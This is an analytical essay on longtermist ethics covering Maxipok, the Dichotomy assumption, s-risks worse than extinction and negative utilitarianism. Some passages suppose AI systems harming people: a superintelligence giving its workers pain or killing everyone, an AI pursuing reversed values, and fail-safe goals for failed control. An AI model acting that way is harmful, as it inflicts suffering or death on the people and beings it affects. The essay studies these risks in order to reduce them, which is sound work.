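In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), William MacAskill and Guive Assadi examine Dichotomy, the assumption behind Maxipok. They define value as the difference that intelligent life originating with humans makes to the value of the universe. Dichotomy is the claim that the probability distribution of this value has two sharp peaks, one at or near zero and one at a high value, with little in between. It also includes the claim that nothing people do can move outcomes away from the peaks.

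Maxipok follows from Dichotomy given two further assumptions, that people can meaningfully change the probability of the low-value cluster and that differences within each cluster are tiny compared with the gap between them. MacAskill and Assadi accept both for the sake of argument. Stated precisely, Maxipok is the claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long term, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best at reducing existential risk. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible overall benefit might have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible benefit from risk reduction.

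Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. He thought it would be less useful if many equally plausible scenarios varied continuously in value.

### Splitting an action's impact

To compare risk reduction with other ways of improving the future, MacAskill and Assadi split an action's effect on expected value into two parts. Let x be the action and b a baseline in which someone wastes the time or money instead. Px is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe given x, and Kx is the expected value of the future given x and no catastrophe. Pb and Kb are the same quantities for b.

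We also need a value for the futures in which catastrophe happens. If we call it Lx, the expected value of the action is

PxKx + (1 - Px)Lx.

The corresponding value for the baseline is PbKb + (1 - Pb)Lb. If Lx and Lb are both zero, the action's advantage over the baseline is PxKx - PbKb. Adding and subtracting PxKb gives MacAskill and Assadi's formula:

(Px - Pb)Kb + Px(Kx - Kb).

They call the first part existential impact, because it comes from changing the probability of catastrophe, and the second part trajectory impact, because it comes from changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe.

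The formula therefore values catastrophe at zero. This would be harmless if every catastrophe had the same value, because we could rescale to set that value to zero. But Extinction and Dystopia differ in value, so no rescaling can put both at zero. An action that replaces one with the other changes L, and the formula leaves out the term (1 - Px)(Lx - Lb), which is the gain from making catastrophes less bad. So although MacAskill and Assadi use this measure to argue against Maxipok, it relies on Maxipok's assumption that differences among catastrophes don't matter.

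### The world-government case

The formula helps explain the paper's main example of a case where following Maxipok would be a mistake. In this example, advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the power to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but it would also entrench authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times.

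If a good future without the world government is worth 1, then Pb is 0.99, Px is 1, Kb is 1 and Kx is 0.95. The existential impact is (1 - 0.99) × 1 = +0.01, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 - 1) = -0.05. The world government therefore causes a net loss of 0.04, or 4% of the value of a good future, but following Maxipok would mean choosing it.

With these assumptions, the world government is worthwhile only if it removes an extinction risk greater than 5%. The verdict also depends on the risk lasting only one century. If the 1% risk came back every century and the world government removed it permanently, the chance of surviving six centuries without the government would be 0.99^6, or about 94%. From then on, each century's expected value would be higher with the government than without it.

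This result also depends on valuing the catastrophe at zero. If the terrorists might cause a lasting dystopia instead of extinction, accepting the world government would be right if that dystopia were worth less than -4. At -4, the expected value without the government is 0.99 - 0.04 = 0.95, the same as with it.

### Three reasons to expect two clusters

One possible reason to believe Dichotomy is that decent civilisations tend to become excellent ones. Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would eventually approach the best possible course. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures objects that come close enough. A society good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might go on to achieve 90%.

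An argument about how people spend great wealth gives this some support. Suppose a person's utility is 100 ln(x) + y, where x is what she spends on herself and y is what she spends on moral goods. An extra unit spent on moral goods always adds 1, while an extra unit spent on herself adds 100/x, which falls below 1 once she has spent 100. She therefore spends everything beyond that on moral goods, which is 90% of her wealth if she has 1,000 units and 99.99% if she has a million. As civilisation becomes richer, even people with weak moral preferences could spend most of their resources on moral goods.

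The spending argument explains why certain preferences might come to dominate, but those preferences may not be for things that are good. People could spend their wealth on endless temples to a favoured god. Some selfish desires are also hard to satisfy, such as the desire to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, their competition has no natural end. An immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

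Dichotomy might also be true if value has a low upper limit. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live happy and free lives, with little suffering among humans or other beings. It seems unreasonable to trade a guarantee of this world for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. If so, the common-sense utopia may be close to the limit, and many other surviving civilisations could get close too.

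The limit has to be low enough for most surviving civilisations to approach it but high enough that ours hasn't already done so, which leaves a narrow range. A limit also makes the value of what people do now depend on how well ancient societies or distant aliens fared, because their welfare counts towards the total. MacAskill and Assadi's most important objection concerns bad futures. They imagine an "infernotopia" in which the solar system's resources support a huge number of beings in excruciating suffering. Suppose a technology would either end civilisation painlessly before this began or make the infernotopia ten times as large. If having ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, the technology is worth using only when the chance of the larger infernotopia is below 10%. MacAskill and Assadi find this conclusion fairly plausible, which is another reason to doubt that value has a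 lower limit.

If value has an upper limit but no lower limit, failures no longer cluster near zero. There are roughly 10^22 accessible star systems, so if a common-sense utopia is close to the upper limit, the worst feasible future could be more than 10^22 times as bad as the upper limit is good. If the chance of that future were greater than one in 10^22, extinction would then be better than survival in expectation, contrary to what Maxipok assumes.

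Parfit had already rejected views that cap how much the quantity of happiness in a period can add to value but don't cap how much suffering can subtract. Suppose happiness counts only up to 1,000 units and suffering counts without limit. A society with 900 units of happiness and 10 of suffering has a value of +890. A thousand such societies existing at once have 900,000 units of happiness, of which only 1,000 count, and 10,000 units of suffering, so their combined value is -9,000. It is hard to believe that copying a good society could produce a disaster when the copies are as happy as the original.

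The remaining argument for Dichotomy is that the best uses of resources might be vastly better than nearly all other likely uses. MacAskill and Assadi call whatever produces the most value per unit of resources "valorium". If valorium is more than a thousand times as good as the alternatives, any future without it is comparatively worthless.

The evidence is mixed on how much human experiences differ in intensity. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. In one survey, more than half the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight increase roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do the same.

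MacAskill and Assadi also propose a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of your life and ten neutral years that begin with three days of the best possible experience. Three days are about 1/1,200 of ten years, so someone who prefers the first option values the best possible experience at less than about 1,200 times their own best moments. MacAskill and Assadi think either that the first option is better or that the answer is unclear. But humans didn't evolve to be happy, so our imagination may be a poor guide to what other beings could feel. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about whether the best uses of resources are so extreme.

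Even if the best uses of resources are far more valuable than others, this doesn't justify counting dystopias as zero. MacAskill and Assadi's precise version of the claim compares the best uses only with other uses that have positive value. If some way of producing suffering is as efficient as valorium is at producing value, a future that uses it could be as far below zero as the best future is above it.

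### Divided resources, uncertainty and lasting effects

MacAskill and Assadi have two more general objections to Dichotomy. One is that different groups may control different parts of the universe. If a third of all resources go to groups that produce valorium and the rest to groups that produce almost nothing of value, the future achieves about a third of its potential. Other divisions could put that share anywhere from 0% to 100%.

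A reader objected in an online discussion that a division among vast numbers of groups might have the opposite effect, because differences between groups would average out. Most surviving civilisations would then have about the same total value, and avoiding extinction before the division would matter most. This could restore the two clusters if the average were hard to change. But the average depends on the values of those who settle the universe, and MacAskill and Assadi think people could influence those values beforehand.

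They also object that nobody should be confident about any of this. If someone thinks Dichotomy is 50% likely and otherwise expects all levels of value to be equally probable, half of their probability is spread evenly between the extremes. Dichotomy might still dominate their decisions if the best futures are much better under Dichotomy than under the alternatives. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this reasoning favours ever more extreme theories. A theory on which valorium is a hundred thousand times as good as the alternatives would outweigh one on which it is a thousand times as good, and a still more extreme theory would outweigh that. The expected value could then exceed any finite number.

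One could instead defend Maxipok by arguing that only existential catastrophes have permanent effects. But if even global dictatorships eventually disappear, this argument supports maximising the chance of survival and gives no reason to worry about dystopias. MacAskill and Assadi think that permanent effects are reasonably likely to begin this century, and at least as likely as extinction. Advanced AI systems could copy themselves and enforce a constitution indefinitely. Groups that settle other stars might also keep their territory forever, because the distances would make attacks difficult. MacAskill and Assadi therefore want people to work on a broader category of "grand challenges", where decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%.

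### Maxipok as a heuristic

A critic in the online discussion replied that MacAskill and Assadi had attacked a stronger principle than Bostrom's. Bostrom calls maxipok at best a rule of thumb, and a rule of thumb isn't true or false. On this view, we should judge it by how often it leads to good decisions compared with other rules that the same people might follow. A single case in which it leads to the wrong choice of world government doesn't show that it fails this test.

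The critic also proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most permanent changes that would keep humanity from the best outcomes might leave it with less than 10% of the value it could otherwise achieve. Those changes would then be existential catastrophes themselves, and following Maxipok would mean preventing them. Exceptions could include a permanent division of the universe between groups with good and bad values, or a world government that reduces the achievable value by only 5%. Another reader pointed out that rival governments may find it easier to agree not to destroy the world than to agree on which values to make permanent.

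This is a reasonable defence of Maxipok for people choosing between reducing existential risk and doing something else, but it is less convincing for people choosing which catastrophe to prevent. Maxipok gives the foundation no reason to prefer either of its two programmes, because both raise the chance of success equally, even though preventing Dystopia does more good on the total view.

### Surviving and flourishing

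*Better Futures* separates the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, which MacAskill calls Surviving (S), from the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it, which he calls Flourishing (F). The expected value of the future is approximately S × F. As an illustration, MacAskill suggests that S is 80% and F is 10% of the value of a best feasible future, which gives an expected value of 8%. Raising S to 100% would add 2 percentage points, while raising F to 100% would add 72, or 36 times as much. MacAskill grants that improving F is probably harder, so he concludes only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority.

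The term "existential risk" doesn't distinguish extinction from dystopia. *Existential risk, and an alternative framework* points out that a 20% existential risk doesn't imply an 80% chance of survival.

In a supplement to *Better Futures*, MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell count a future as a failure to survive if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. If Flourishing is the best feasible future, then Extinction, Balanced and Machine world are failures to survive, while Dystopia, at -50%, and Mediocre, at 10%, count as surviving. MacAskill and Trammell state that risks of astronomical suffering affect F.

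Suppose there is an 80% chance of Flourishing and a 20% chance of Extinction. S is 80% and F is 100%, so the expected value is 80%. If Dystopia replaces Extinction, S rises to 100%, but F falls to 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × -50% = 70%, so the expected value falls to 70%. The formula correctly counts this change as a loss, even though humanity is now certain to survive. Under Maxipok, the two cases are equally good, because the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe is 80% in both.

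MacAskill and Trammell assume that F is positive, which makes it good to raise S. But they warn that the worlds in which someone prevents a catastrophe may be worse than average. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. The average F is 10%. If someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, so the average F is only 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%. MacAskill and Trammell add that extreme suffering might also be more likely in dangerous worlds. F could then be negative in the worlds that people save, even if it were positive on average, and preventing the catastrophe would make things worse.

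## The view that some dystopias are far worse than extinction

On the total view, Dystopia is worse than Extinction even if suffering counts no more than happiness, and the gap grows with the population. If 10^20 people lived at -10, the total would be -10^21.

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, point out that under classical utilitarianism (the total view, with welfare understood as happiness minus suffering), a future with 10^20 happy people may be as good as a future with 10^20 miserable people is bad. So if extinction is an enormous loss because of the number of happy people who could have lived later, a future with the same number of equally miserable people would be vastly worse than extinction.

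Theories based on other values mostly lead to the same conclusion. As Sotala and Gloor note, minds in extreme suffering probably aren't flourishing, have many unsatisfied preferences, and lack most of what philosophers put on lists of objective goods. Under a theory of rights, the objection would be that a mind that can't escape its suffering has no meaningful autonomy.

Health economists make a similar ranking for individuals when they give some illnesses negative values, meaning worse than death. In a survey that Sotala and Gloor cite, most hospital patients with serious illnesses judged incontinence, reliance on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed to be worse than death. Some patients may have been wrong about what these conditions are like, but some people who have such conditions choose euthanasia where it is legal. The analogy is limited, because a person can reasonably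 want to die after a life that was well worth living. Seventy years at +1 followed by one year at -5 still total +65. A world is worse than extinction only if the bad lives in it are bad enough when each is taken as a whole.

Bostrom's 2013 chart of risks had a column for "hellish" severity, beyond "terminal", but he put no concrete outcome in it. Sotala and Gloor add a "global hellscape" to that column and spend most of their paper on how one could arise.

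### Which dystopias fall below extinction

On the total view, a dystopia is worse than extinction if its total welfare is negative. A permanent tyranny whose hundred subjects each have a welfare of +2 has the same value as Mediocre, so it ranks above extinction, however unjust it is. If each subject's welfare is -2, the total is -200 and the tyranny ranks below extinction. Under maxipok, both tyrannies are existential catastrophes, since both destroy most of the future's potential value.

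The size of a persecuted minority can determine whether a dystopia's total falls above or below zero, the value of extinction. Suppose a regime has 90 loyal subjects with lives at +5 and 10 prisoners with lives at -30. The total is 450 - 300 = +150. If it imprisons ten of the loyal subjects, the total becomes 400 - 600 = -200. The total also depends on whose lives are counted. Mediocre has a total of +200, but if its people also kept 300 farm animals with lives at -1, counting the animals would bring the total to -100.

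Outsiders can misjudge these figures. Sotala and Gloor discuss a study of people in the slums of Calcutta, who were less satisfied with their lives than richer people but more satisfied than one might expect. One mother who had lost two daughters took joy in her surviving son and his new job at a bakery. Life satisfaction isn't the same as how people feel from hour to hour, so the study doesn't show how much they suffered. But it is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a poor and oppressed population would have been better off never existing.

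Sotala and Gloor distinguish three kinds of bad future:

- In an astronomical suffering outcome, part of the population at some time suffers so severely that the total far exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history.
- In a net suffering outcome, people with mostly unhappy lives at some time outnumber people with mostly happy ones.
- In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, the unhappy outnumber the happy among everyone who will ever live.

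They expect classical utilitarians to tolerate the first two if they are necessary for a larger amount of happiness, but never the third. Their illustration gives each happy life a value of +1 and each unhappy life a value of -1, so counting people is the same as adding up welfare. With more realistic lives, the two can differ, and the total view ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare over all time. Sixty people at -1 and forty at +10 would be a net suffering outcome even though their total is +340, while ninety people at +10 and ten at -100 would not be one, even though their total is -100.

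A future in which an s-risk comes about can still be much better than extinction. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation concerned with suffering in the long-term future, gives the example of adding 10^25 unhappy beings to a future with 10^35 happy ones. The number of unhappy beings is enormous, but there are ten billion happy beings for each of them. The center counts this as an s-risk but not an existential risk, whereas the talk *Why s-risks are the worst existential risks* treats all s-risks as existential risks.

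### How such worlds might arise

Researchers who work on s-risks sort them by cause. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* uses a three-part typology by the researcher Tobias Baumann. Incidental s-risks are side effects of pursuing some other goal. Agential s-risks involve someone who causes suffering on purpose. Natural s-risks occur without a powerful agent, as with the suffering of wild animals.

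Factory farming is the usual precedent for incidental s-risks. According to DiGiovanni, the meat industry has killed at least 10 billion land animals a year since 1970, and the number had risen to about 70 billion a year by 2020. People want cheap meat, and the methods that produce it cause animals to suffer, though few people want that suffering.

Future minds could be in a similar position. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, might build robots and software agents to do its work. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, so Sotala and Gloor suggest that an AI might give its workers something like pain if that were the most efficient way to control them. It might have less use for joy. On one psychological theory, positive emotions encourage play and exploration, which build an individual's skills and friendships, and a central planner might not want its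 workers to gain these. This is speculative, and it depends on whether such workers could feel anything. If suffering requires a specific kind of self-model, it would be rarer than if simple algorithms can suffer.

A well-meaning AI could also cause suffering. Bostrom once estimated that each second of delay in settling space loses 10^14 potential lives. Sotala and Gloor imagine a classical utilitarian superintelligence that takes this figure literally. It might build its spacecraft using workers that suffer if developing a kinder design would take longer. On the total view, this could even be right, because the happiness gained could outweigh the suffering.

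Competition could also produce misery without a single ruler. Bostrom considered a future economy of digital copies of human minds, in which anxious or unhappy workers might be the most productive. The economist Robin Hanson expects such workers to work most of the time but be generally happy. Sotala and Gloor reply that his argument works only if what is profitable also happens to be good for the workers.

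Deliberate harm could come from sadists, from people who want to punish their enemies, or from the two sides of a conflict. The Center for Reducing Suffering, another research group, considers powerful people with narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits especially dangerous, and gives Hitler and Stalin as examples. People who aren't sadistic can also make threats. If only one side in a conflict cares about suffering, the other can threaten to create miserable minds unless it gets its way, and the threat is effective because the first side wants to prevent that suffering.

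Technologies that make a good future larger would make a bad one larger too. Suppose that space settlement multiplies the population of every populated world by a million. Flourishing rises from 2000 to 2 billion, Dystopia falls from -1000 to -1 billion, and Extinction stays at 0. Moving one percentage point of probability from Extinction to Dystopia now lowers expected value by 10 million instead of 10. A gamble between Flourishing and Dystopia is still as good as Extinction at odds of one to two (Flourishing to Dystopia), because both worlds grew by the same factor.

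Technology could change the quality and length of lives as well. Medicine that kept people healthy indefinitely would also let a regime punish prisoners indefinitely, and new kinds of mind might be able to suffer more intensely than any animal can now. In *Risks of astronomical future suffering*, Tomasik (2011) concludes that settling space would probably increase total suffering. He does not recommend opposing it, since many people care about humanity spreading into space. He recommends working to make an intergalactic future good if it happens, rather than promoting it.

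### Two policies and the missing term

Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering, extinction*, considers these risks together partly because reducing one can increase another. The seven worlds let us put numbers on such a choice. Suppose Extinction and Dystopia each have a 10% chance and Flourishing has the remaining 80%. A survival policy would shift one percentage point of probability from Extinction to Flourishing, while a mitigation policy would shift five points from Dystopia to Extinction.

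| | Flourishing | Extinction | Dystopia | Chance of catastrophe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither policy | 80% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 1500 |
| Survival policy | 81% | 9% | 10% | 19% | 1520 |
| Mitigation policy | 80% | 15% | 5% | 20% | 1550 |

The survival policy gains 20 and the mitigation policy gains 50, so the total view favours the mitigation policy. Maxipok favours the survival policy because the mitigation policy leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged.

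The mitigation policy doesn't have to involve ending any lives, though it sounds sinister if we picture someone killing the victims of a tyranny. Suppose an AI would wipe out humanity and then fill space with suffering workers. Changing its design so that it left space empty would turn Dystopia into Extinction without causing any more deaths.

The impact formula in *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the mitigation policy no credit, because it leaves out the gain from making catastrophes less bad, (1 - Px)(Lx - Lb), where L is the expected value of the future given a catastrophe. With this term added, and with Extinction kept at zero, the advantage of a policy over the baseline is

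(Px - Pb)(Kb - Lb) + Px(Kx - Kb) + (1 - Px)(Lx - Lb).

The first term now contains Kb - Lb instead of Kb alone, because the gain from avoiding a catastrophe is the difference in value between a good future and an average catastrophe.

Without either policy, half of the catastrophes are Extinction and half are Dystopia, so Lb is -500. The mitigation policy makes three quarters of them Extinction, so Lx is -250. The policy changes neither the chance of avoiding catastrophe nor the value of the future if humanity avoids it, so the first two terms are zero and the last is 0.20 × 250 = 50.

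The survival policy gains 0.01 × 2500 = 25 from the first term. But it prevents only extinctions, so dystopias make up a larger share of the remaining catastrophes, and Lx falls by 26.3 to about -526. The last term is therefore 0.19 × -26.3, or about -5, which brings the total to 20. Using Kb alone in the first term would give an incorrect total of 15.

The total view doesn't always prioritize avoiding the worst outcome. Moving a point from Extinction to Flourishing is worth 20 and moving a point from Dystopia to Extinction is worth 10, so the mitigation policy is better only because it moves five points. If it moved one, the survival policy would be better.

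Some measures might affect both the chance that humanity survives and the chance that its future is good if it does. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks greater global stability would plausibly raise both. It is less sure about disaster shelters, which could save humanity but lead to a worse future if the survivors rebuilt with worse values and fiercer arms races. Sotala and Gloor recommend looking for measures that reduce the risk of either extinction or dystopia without raising the risk of the other, so that people who disagree about which is worse can support them together.

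Another rule, maximin, is to choose the action whose worst possible outcome is best. Bostrom rejected it because he took extinction to be the worst possible outcome of every action, in which case people might as well enjoy themselves now. Sotala and Gloor answer that some outcomes are worse than extinction, so following maximin would mean trying to prevent those, and they suggest that it may not differ much from maxipok. But the two rules can differ greatly. Maximin ranks certain extinction above a 99.9% chance of Flourishing with a 0.1% chance of Dystopia, and maxipok ranks them the other way round. Maximin also can't decide between the survival and mitigation policies, because Dystopia remains possible under both.

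### Ranking the ways AI could fail

Much of the discussion of dystopias worse than extinction concerns AI. Sotala and Gloor observe that earlier writers on superintelligence mostly treated extinction as the worst case, with an AI killing everyone as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. *Varieties of doom* criticizes the use of the single word "doom" for many AI outcomes, some less bad than death and some worse.

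Gloor argued in 2016 for fail-safe measures, which are meant to make the outcome as good as possible if attempts to control an AI fail. One example is a simple fallback goal that takes over when the AI's main goal doesn't meet certain safety criteria. The proposal makes sense only if some failures are worse than others. If every failure were worth zero, Lx - Lb would be zero and a fail-safe measure would have no benefit.

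Yudkowsky draws a similar distinction in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, where he defines a hyperexistential risk as the risk of an AI causing an outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips, which stand for anything worthless. He worries about an AI that contains a complete description of human values, because a small error could reverse its goal and make it pursue whatever people value least. He thinks such catastrophes are much less likely than ordinary extinction, since most simple goals would merely lead an AI to kill everyone. But he wants designers to avoid even tiny probabilities of them because they could be extremely bad.

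He suggests that people who label example outcomes for an AI give death and fates worse than death the same "bad" label, so that the AI doesn't learn to identify the worst ones. The designers would avoid teaching the AI to distinguish extinction from a hyperexistential catastrophe precisely because they rank extinction above it.

On this ranking, an AI whose goals are closer to human values doesn't necessarily produce a better future. Sotala and Gloor warn that a slightly wrong recipe for utopia could lead to much more suffering than a goal that has nothing to do with people. An AI with no interest in humans would not impose moral rules that now seem pointless, but one that learned its values from history might. In Victorian London, for example, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they considered the improper dreams it might cause worse than the pain.

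An indifferent AI might not leave an empty world, though. Yudkowsky uses a universe full of paperclips as his dividing line, assuming it is no worse than extinction. If the workers in the paperclip factories suffered, that universe would rank below extinction. The ranking of the most commonly discussed AI catastrophe therefore depends partly on which machines can suffer, which nobody yet knows.

### Objections from motive and probability

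One objection is that almost nobody wants a world of misery. Bostrom argued in 2003 that a civilisation able to settle space could probably make its inhabitants' lives worth living. Sotala and Gloor accept that people are more likely to optimise the future for good things than for bad ones, but reply that suffering can happen without being anyone's aim. Slave traders, for example, wanted profit, and advances in seafaring helped them ship nearly 12 million Africans into slavery.

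The effective altruist writer Ben West is more hopeful about such cases. He describes people as "not evil, just lazy", and expects them to stop causing suffering once there is an easier way to get what they want. Machines reduced the demand for forced labour, and meat grown from cells might do the same for factory farms. This is a good reason to expect some existing kinds of suffering to disappear, but a weaker reason to expect no new kinds, because the easiest way to do something new may again involve minds that suffer, such as the characters in an elaborate simulated game. West grants that the argument isn't decisive.

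Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, has argued that even a weak preference for good over evil could be enough to make the future good overall. Suppose civilisations devote some of their resources to producing as much pleasure or suffering as possible, and can produce both equally efficiently. If each unit of resources used this way produces 1,000 units of pleasure or suffering, using 1% of all resources for pleasure adds 10 to the average welfare per unit, and using 0.1% for suffering subtracts 1. Even if everything else were slightly miserable, at -1 per unit, the average would be about +8.

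Sotala and Gloor reply that a single ruler without compassion could prevent anyone from producing the pleasure, which would make the total about -2. They add that people who can produce suffering so efficiently can also use it for extortion, which makes enormous amounts of suffering more likely even in futures that are good overall. Shulman's argument makes a negative total seem less likely, but it doesn't rule out large numbers of victims.

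*Beyond Existential Risk* also predicts that a few future actors will try to maximise what is bad, though far fewer than will try to maximise what is good.

A different objection is that the scenarios are too speculative to take seriously. The Center for Reducing Suffering replies that even if each scenario is highly unlikely, the chance that at least one happens may not be negligible. If twenty independent scenarios each had a 1% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 18%. But the scenarios may not be independent, because several require artificial minds to be capable of suffering, and if they aren't, none of those scenarios can happen. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* predicts that the worst cases will occur where several risk factors coincide, which makes them more severe but also means that calculations treating the scenarios as independent can mislead.

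The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that an indifferent AI might accidentally create "happy subroutines" as well as suffering ones. It argues that accidental suffering is still more likely than accidental value, because fewer arrangements of matter are valuable than bad. But the number of possible arrangements is weak evidence of which ones will occur. *Beyond Existential Risk* responds to a similar argument by noting that almost no arrangements of matter produce a working car, yet General Motors makes cars. The counting argument is stronger when nobody is choosing for welfare, but even then an AI would choose arrangements that serve its goals rather than pick one at random.

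The center also suggests that people underestimate these risks because of optimism bias and because extreme suffering is unpleasant to think about. That might explain why few people study the risks, but it doesn't show how likely they are. The center thinks that the future probably contains more happiness than suffering in expectation, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. So one can believe that some dystopias are far worse than extinction and still think that survival is better than extinction in expectation.

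DiGiovanni concedes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction. On the total view, a 10% chance of Extinction in place of Flourishing lowers expected value by 0.10 × 2000 = 200, while a 0.1% chance of Dystopia in place of Flourishing lowers it by only 0.001 × 3000 = 3. For the second risk to lower expected value by 200 as well, Dystopia would have to be worth -198,000, or 99 times as bad as Flourishing is good. But if both worlds have the same resources and can turn them into happiness and suffering equally well, the worst world should be only about as bad as the best is good.

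A small risk can still deserve attention if reducing it takes little effort. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks this may be true of s-risks, because few people work on them and some of the easiest opportunities probably remain. It also argues that steering away from the very worst futures could be easier than creating one with vast happiness and little suffering. Baumann, in *Avoiding the Worst*, accordingly concentrates on s-risks he considers both realistic and avoidable.

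## The view that an empty world cannot be improved on

People who rank Dystopia below Extinction usually still rank Flourishing above Extinction. Negative utilitarians don't, because they rank outcomes only by how little suffering they contain. An empty world contains none, so no other world can be better, and zero is the highest possible value.

Philosophers mostly associate this view with Karl Popper, who wrote that "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure" and that the goal should be "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, turns these remarks into a precise theory of value. He divides welfare into well-being, which is positive, and ill-being, which is negative. On this theory, one outcome is worse than another if it contains more total ill-being. Popper later disowned this reading.

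### How the seven worlds rank

The table compares two versions of this ranking with the total view. In the "pure lives" column, each life consists entirely of happiness or entirely of suffering. In the "mixed lives" column, every life with positive welfare also contains 10 units of suffering and 10 extra units of happiness, so its lifetime welfare is unchanged.

| World | Total view | Negative utilitarianism, pure lives | Negative utilitarianism, mixed lives |
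|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 2000 | 0 | -1000 |
| Unequal | 400 | -500 | -1400 |
| Mediocre | 200 | 0 | -1000 |
| Balanced | 0 | -500 | -1000 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Machine world | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dystopia | -1000 | -1000 | -1000 |

With pure lives, Unequal and Balanced tie at -500 and the four worlds without suffering tie at zero. But real lives contain some suffering, and with mixed lives Flourishing falls below Extinction and Unequal comes last. Flourishing ties with Dystopia because the ordinary pains of a hundred happy people add up to as much as the misery of a hundred wretched ones.

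Mogensen notes that Popper's remarks also allow happiness to break ties. With pure lives, Flourishing would then rank first, Mediocre second, and Extinction and Machine world joint third. But if anyone in Flourishing suffers at all, even from a toothache, Flourishing and Extinction are not tied, so the tie-breaker doesn't affect how they compare.

Negative utilitarianism belongs to a family of minimalist axiologies, on which value consists only in the absence of bad things, not necessarily just suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering* describes the view that ethics is about solving problems, which may include injustice, frustrated preferences and premature death. Someone in agony is a victim, but there is no victim when a happy person never comes to exist. Creating bliss elsewhere also does nothing for a person in agony, so on this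 view it can't cancel out the agony.

If premature death counts as a problem, a sudden extinction does harm even if nobody feels anything, whereas a gradual decline in births might do none. Either way, the resulting empty world would have no problems.

In one of his *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2023), Magnus Vinding argues from the nature of experience that suffering has no positive counterpart. If he is right, and if welfare depends only on experience, then no life can have welfare above zero, and Flourishing, as the table describes it, is impossible.

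Mogensen says that few contemporary philosophers take negative utilitarianism seriously, though he finds something compelling in the idea that suffering calls for a response in a way that a mere lack of pleasure doesn't. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* disputes the claim that no philosophers support the view. Its examples include Thomas Metzinger, who proposes a "principle of negative utilitarianism", and Clark Wolf, who thinks population choices should aim to minimise suffering and deprivation.

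### The painless weapon

In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart imagined a weapon that could kill every human being instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would suffer at least a little if they lived on, so negative utilitarianism seems to imply that using the weapon would make the world better. Many philosophers treat this as a decisive objection to the theory.

The argument overlooks other animals. Suppose humans would have suffered 1,000 units, but the wild animals that multiply in their absence suffer 1,500. Using the weapon then increases total suffering. Mogensen thinks Smart should have said that negative utilitarianism favours the extinction of all beings with welfare. Smart came close to saying this when he called the weapon's user a "world-exploder" and a saviour of the animals as well as mankind.

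In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) replies that the people who make this objection usually hold another form of consequentialism, most often traditional utilitarianism, which has similar implications. He imagines someone who can kill everyone on Earth and replace them with new beings whose total well-being would be slightly greater. Suppose the people in Mediocre have 100 units of welfare ahead of them, and their replacements would have 101. On the total view, killing and replacing them improves the world. Knutsson argues that anyone who rejects negative utilitarianism because of the weapon, but accepts the total view, has to explain why replacement is much less of a problem. He doesn't use the case to refute traditional utilitarianism.

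A defender of the total view could answer that it at least treats the deaths as a loss, which something else must make up for. That is a real difference, though it may not matter to the people who would be killed. Knutsson's reply is weaker against critics who think nobody may kill innocent people to improve the world, since they can reject both killings. It also leaves open how to value extinction when no one is killed by anyone else. If a natural disaster painlessly ended all sentient life tomorrow, and Flourishing would otherwise have followed, the disaster would be an enormous loss on the total view but a gain under negative utilitarianism. Many people will find the negative utilitarian conclusion hard to believe even though nobody has done anything wrong.

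Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, instead revises the theory to avoid a duty to end all sentient life, basing value on needs rather than on pleasure and pain.

### Why few negative utilitarians want to cause extinction

The online post *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong* lists negative utilitarianism among the views that might support letting humanity die out. Several readers replied that most people with suffering-focused views don't endorse causing extinction, and neither do the main research organisations working on these views.

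Some of their reasons concern the likely consequences. Conflict, polarisation and careless AI development raise the risk of enormous suffering as well as extinction, so a negative utilitarian has reason to oppose them. Human extinction would leave wild animals to suffer with nobody to help them, and new species might evolve that suffer more. If aliens exist, they might take over resources that humans would have used, perhaps with worse results. A more compassionate humanity might one day relieve suffering on other planets. One commenter added that an impartial concern for suffering supports strong rules of thumb favouring cooperation and nonviolence.

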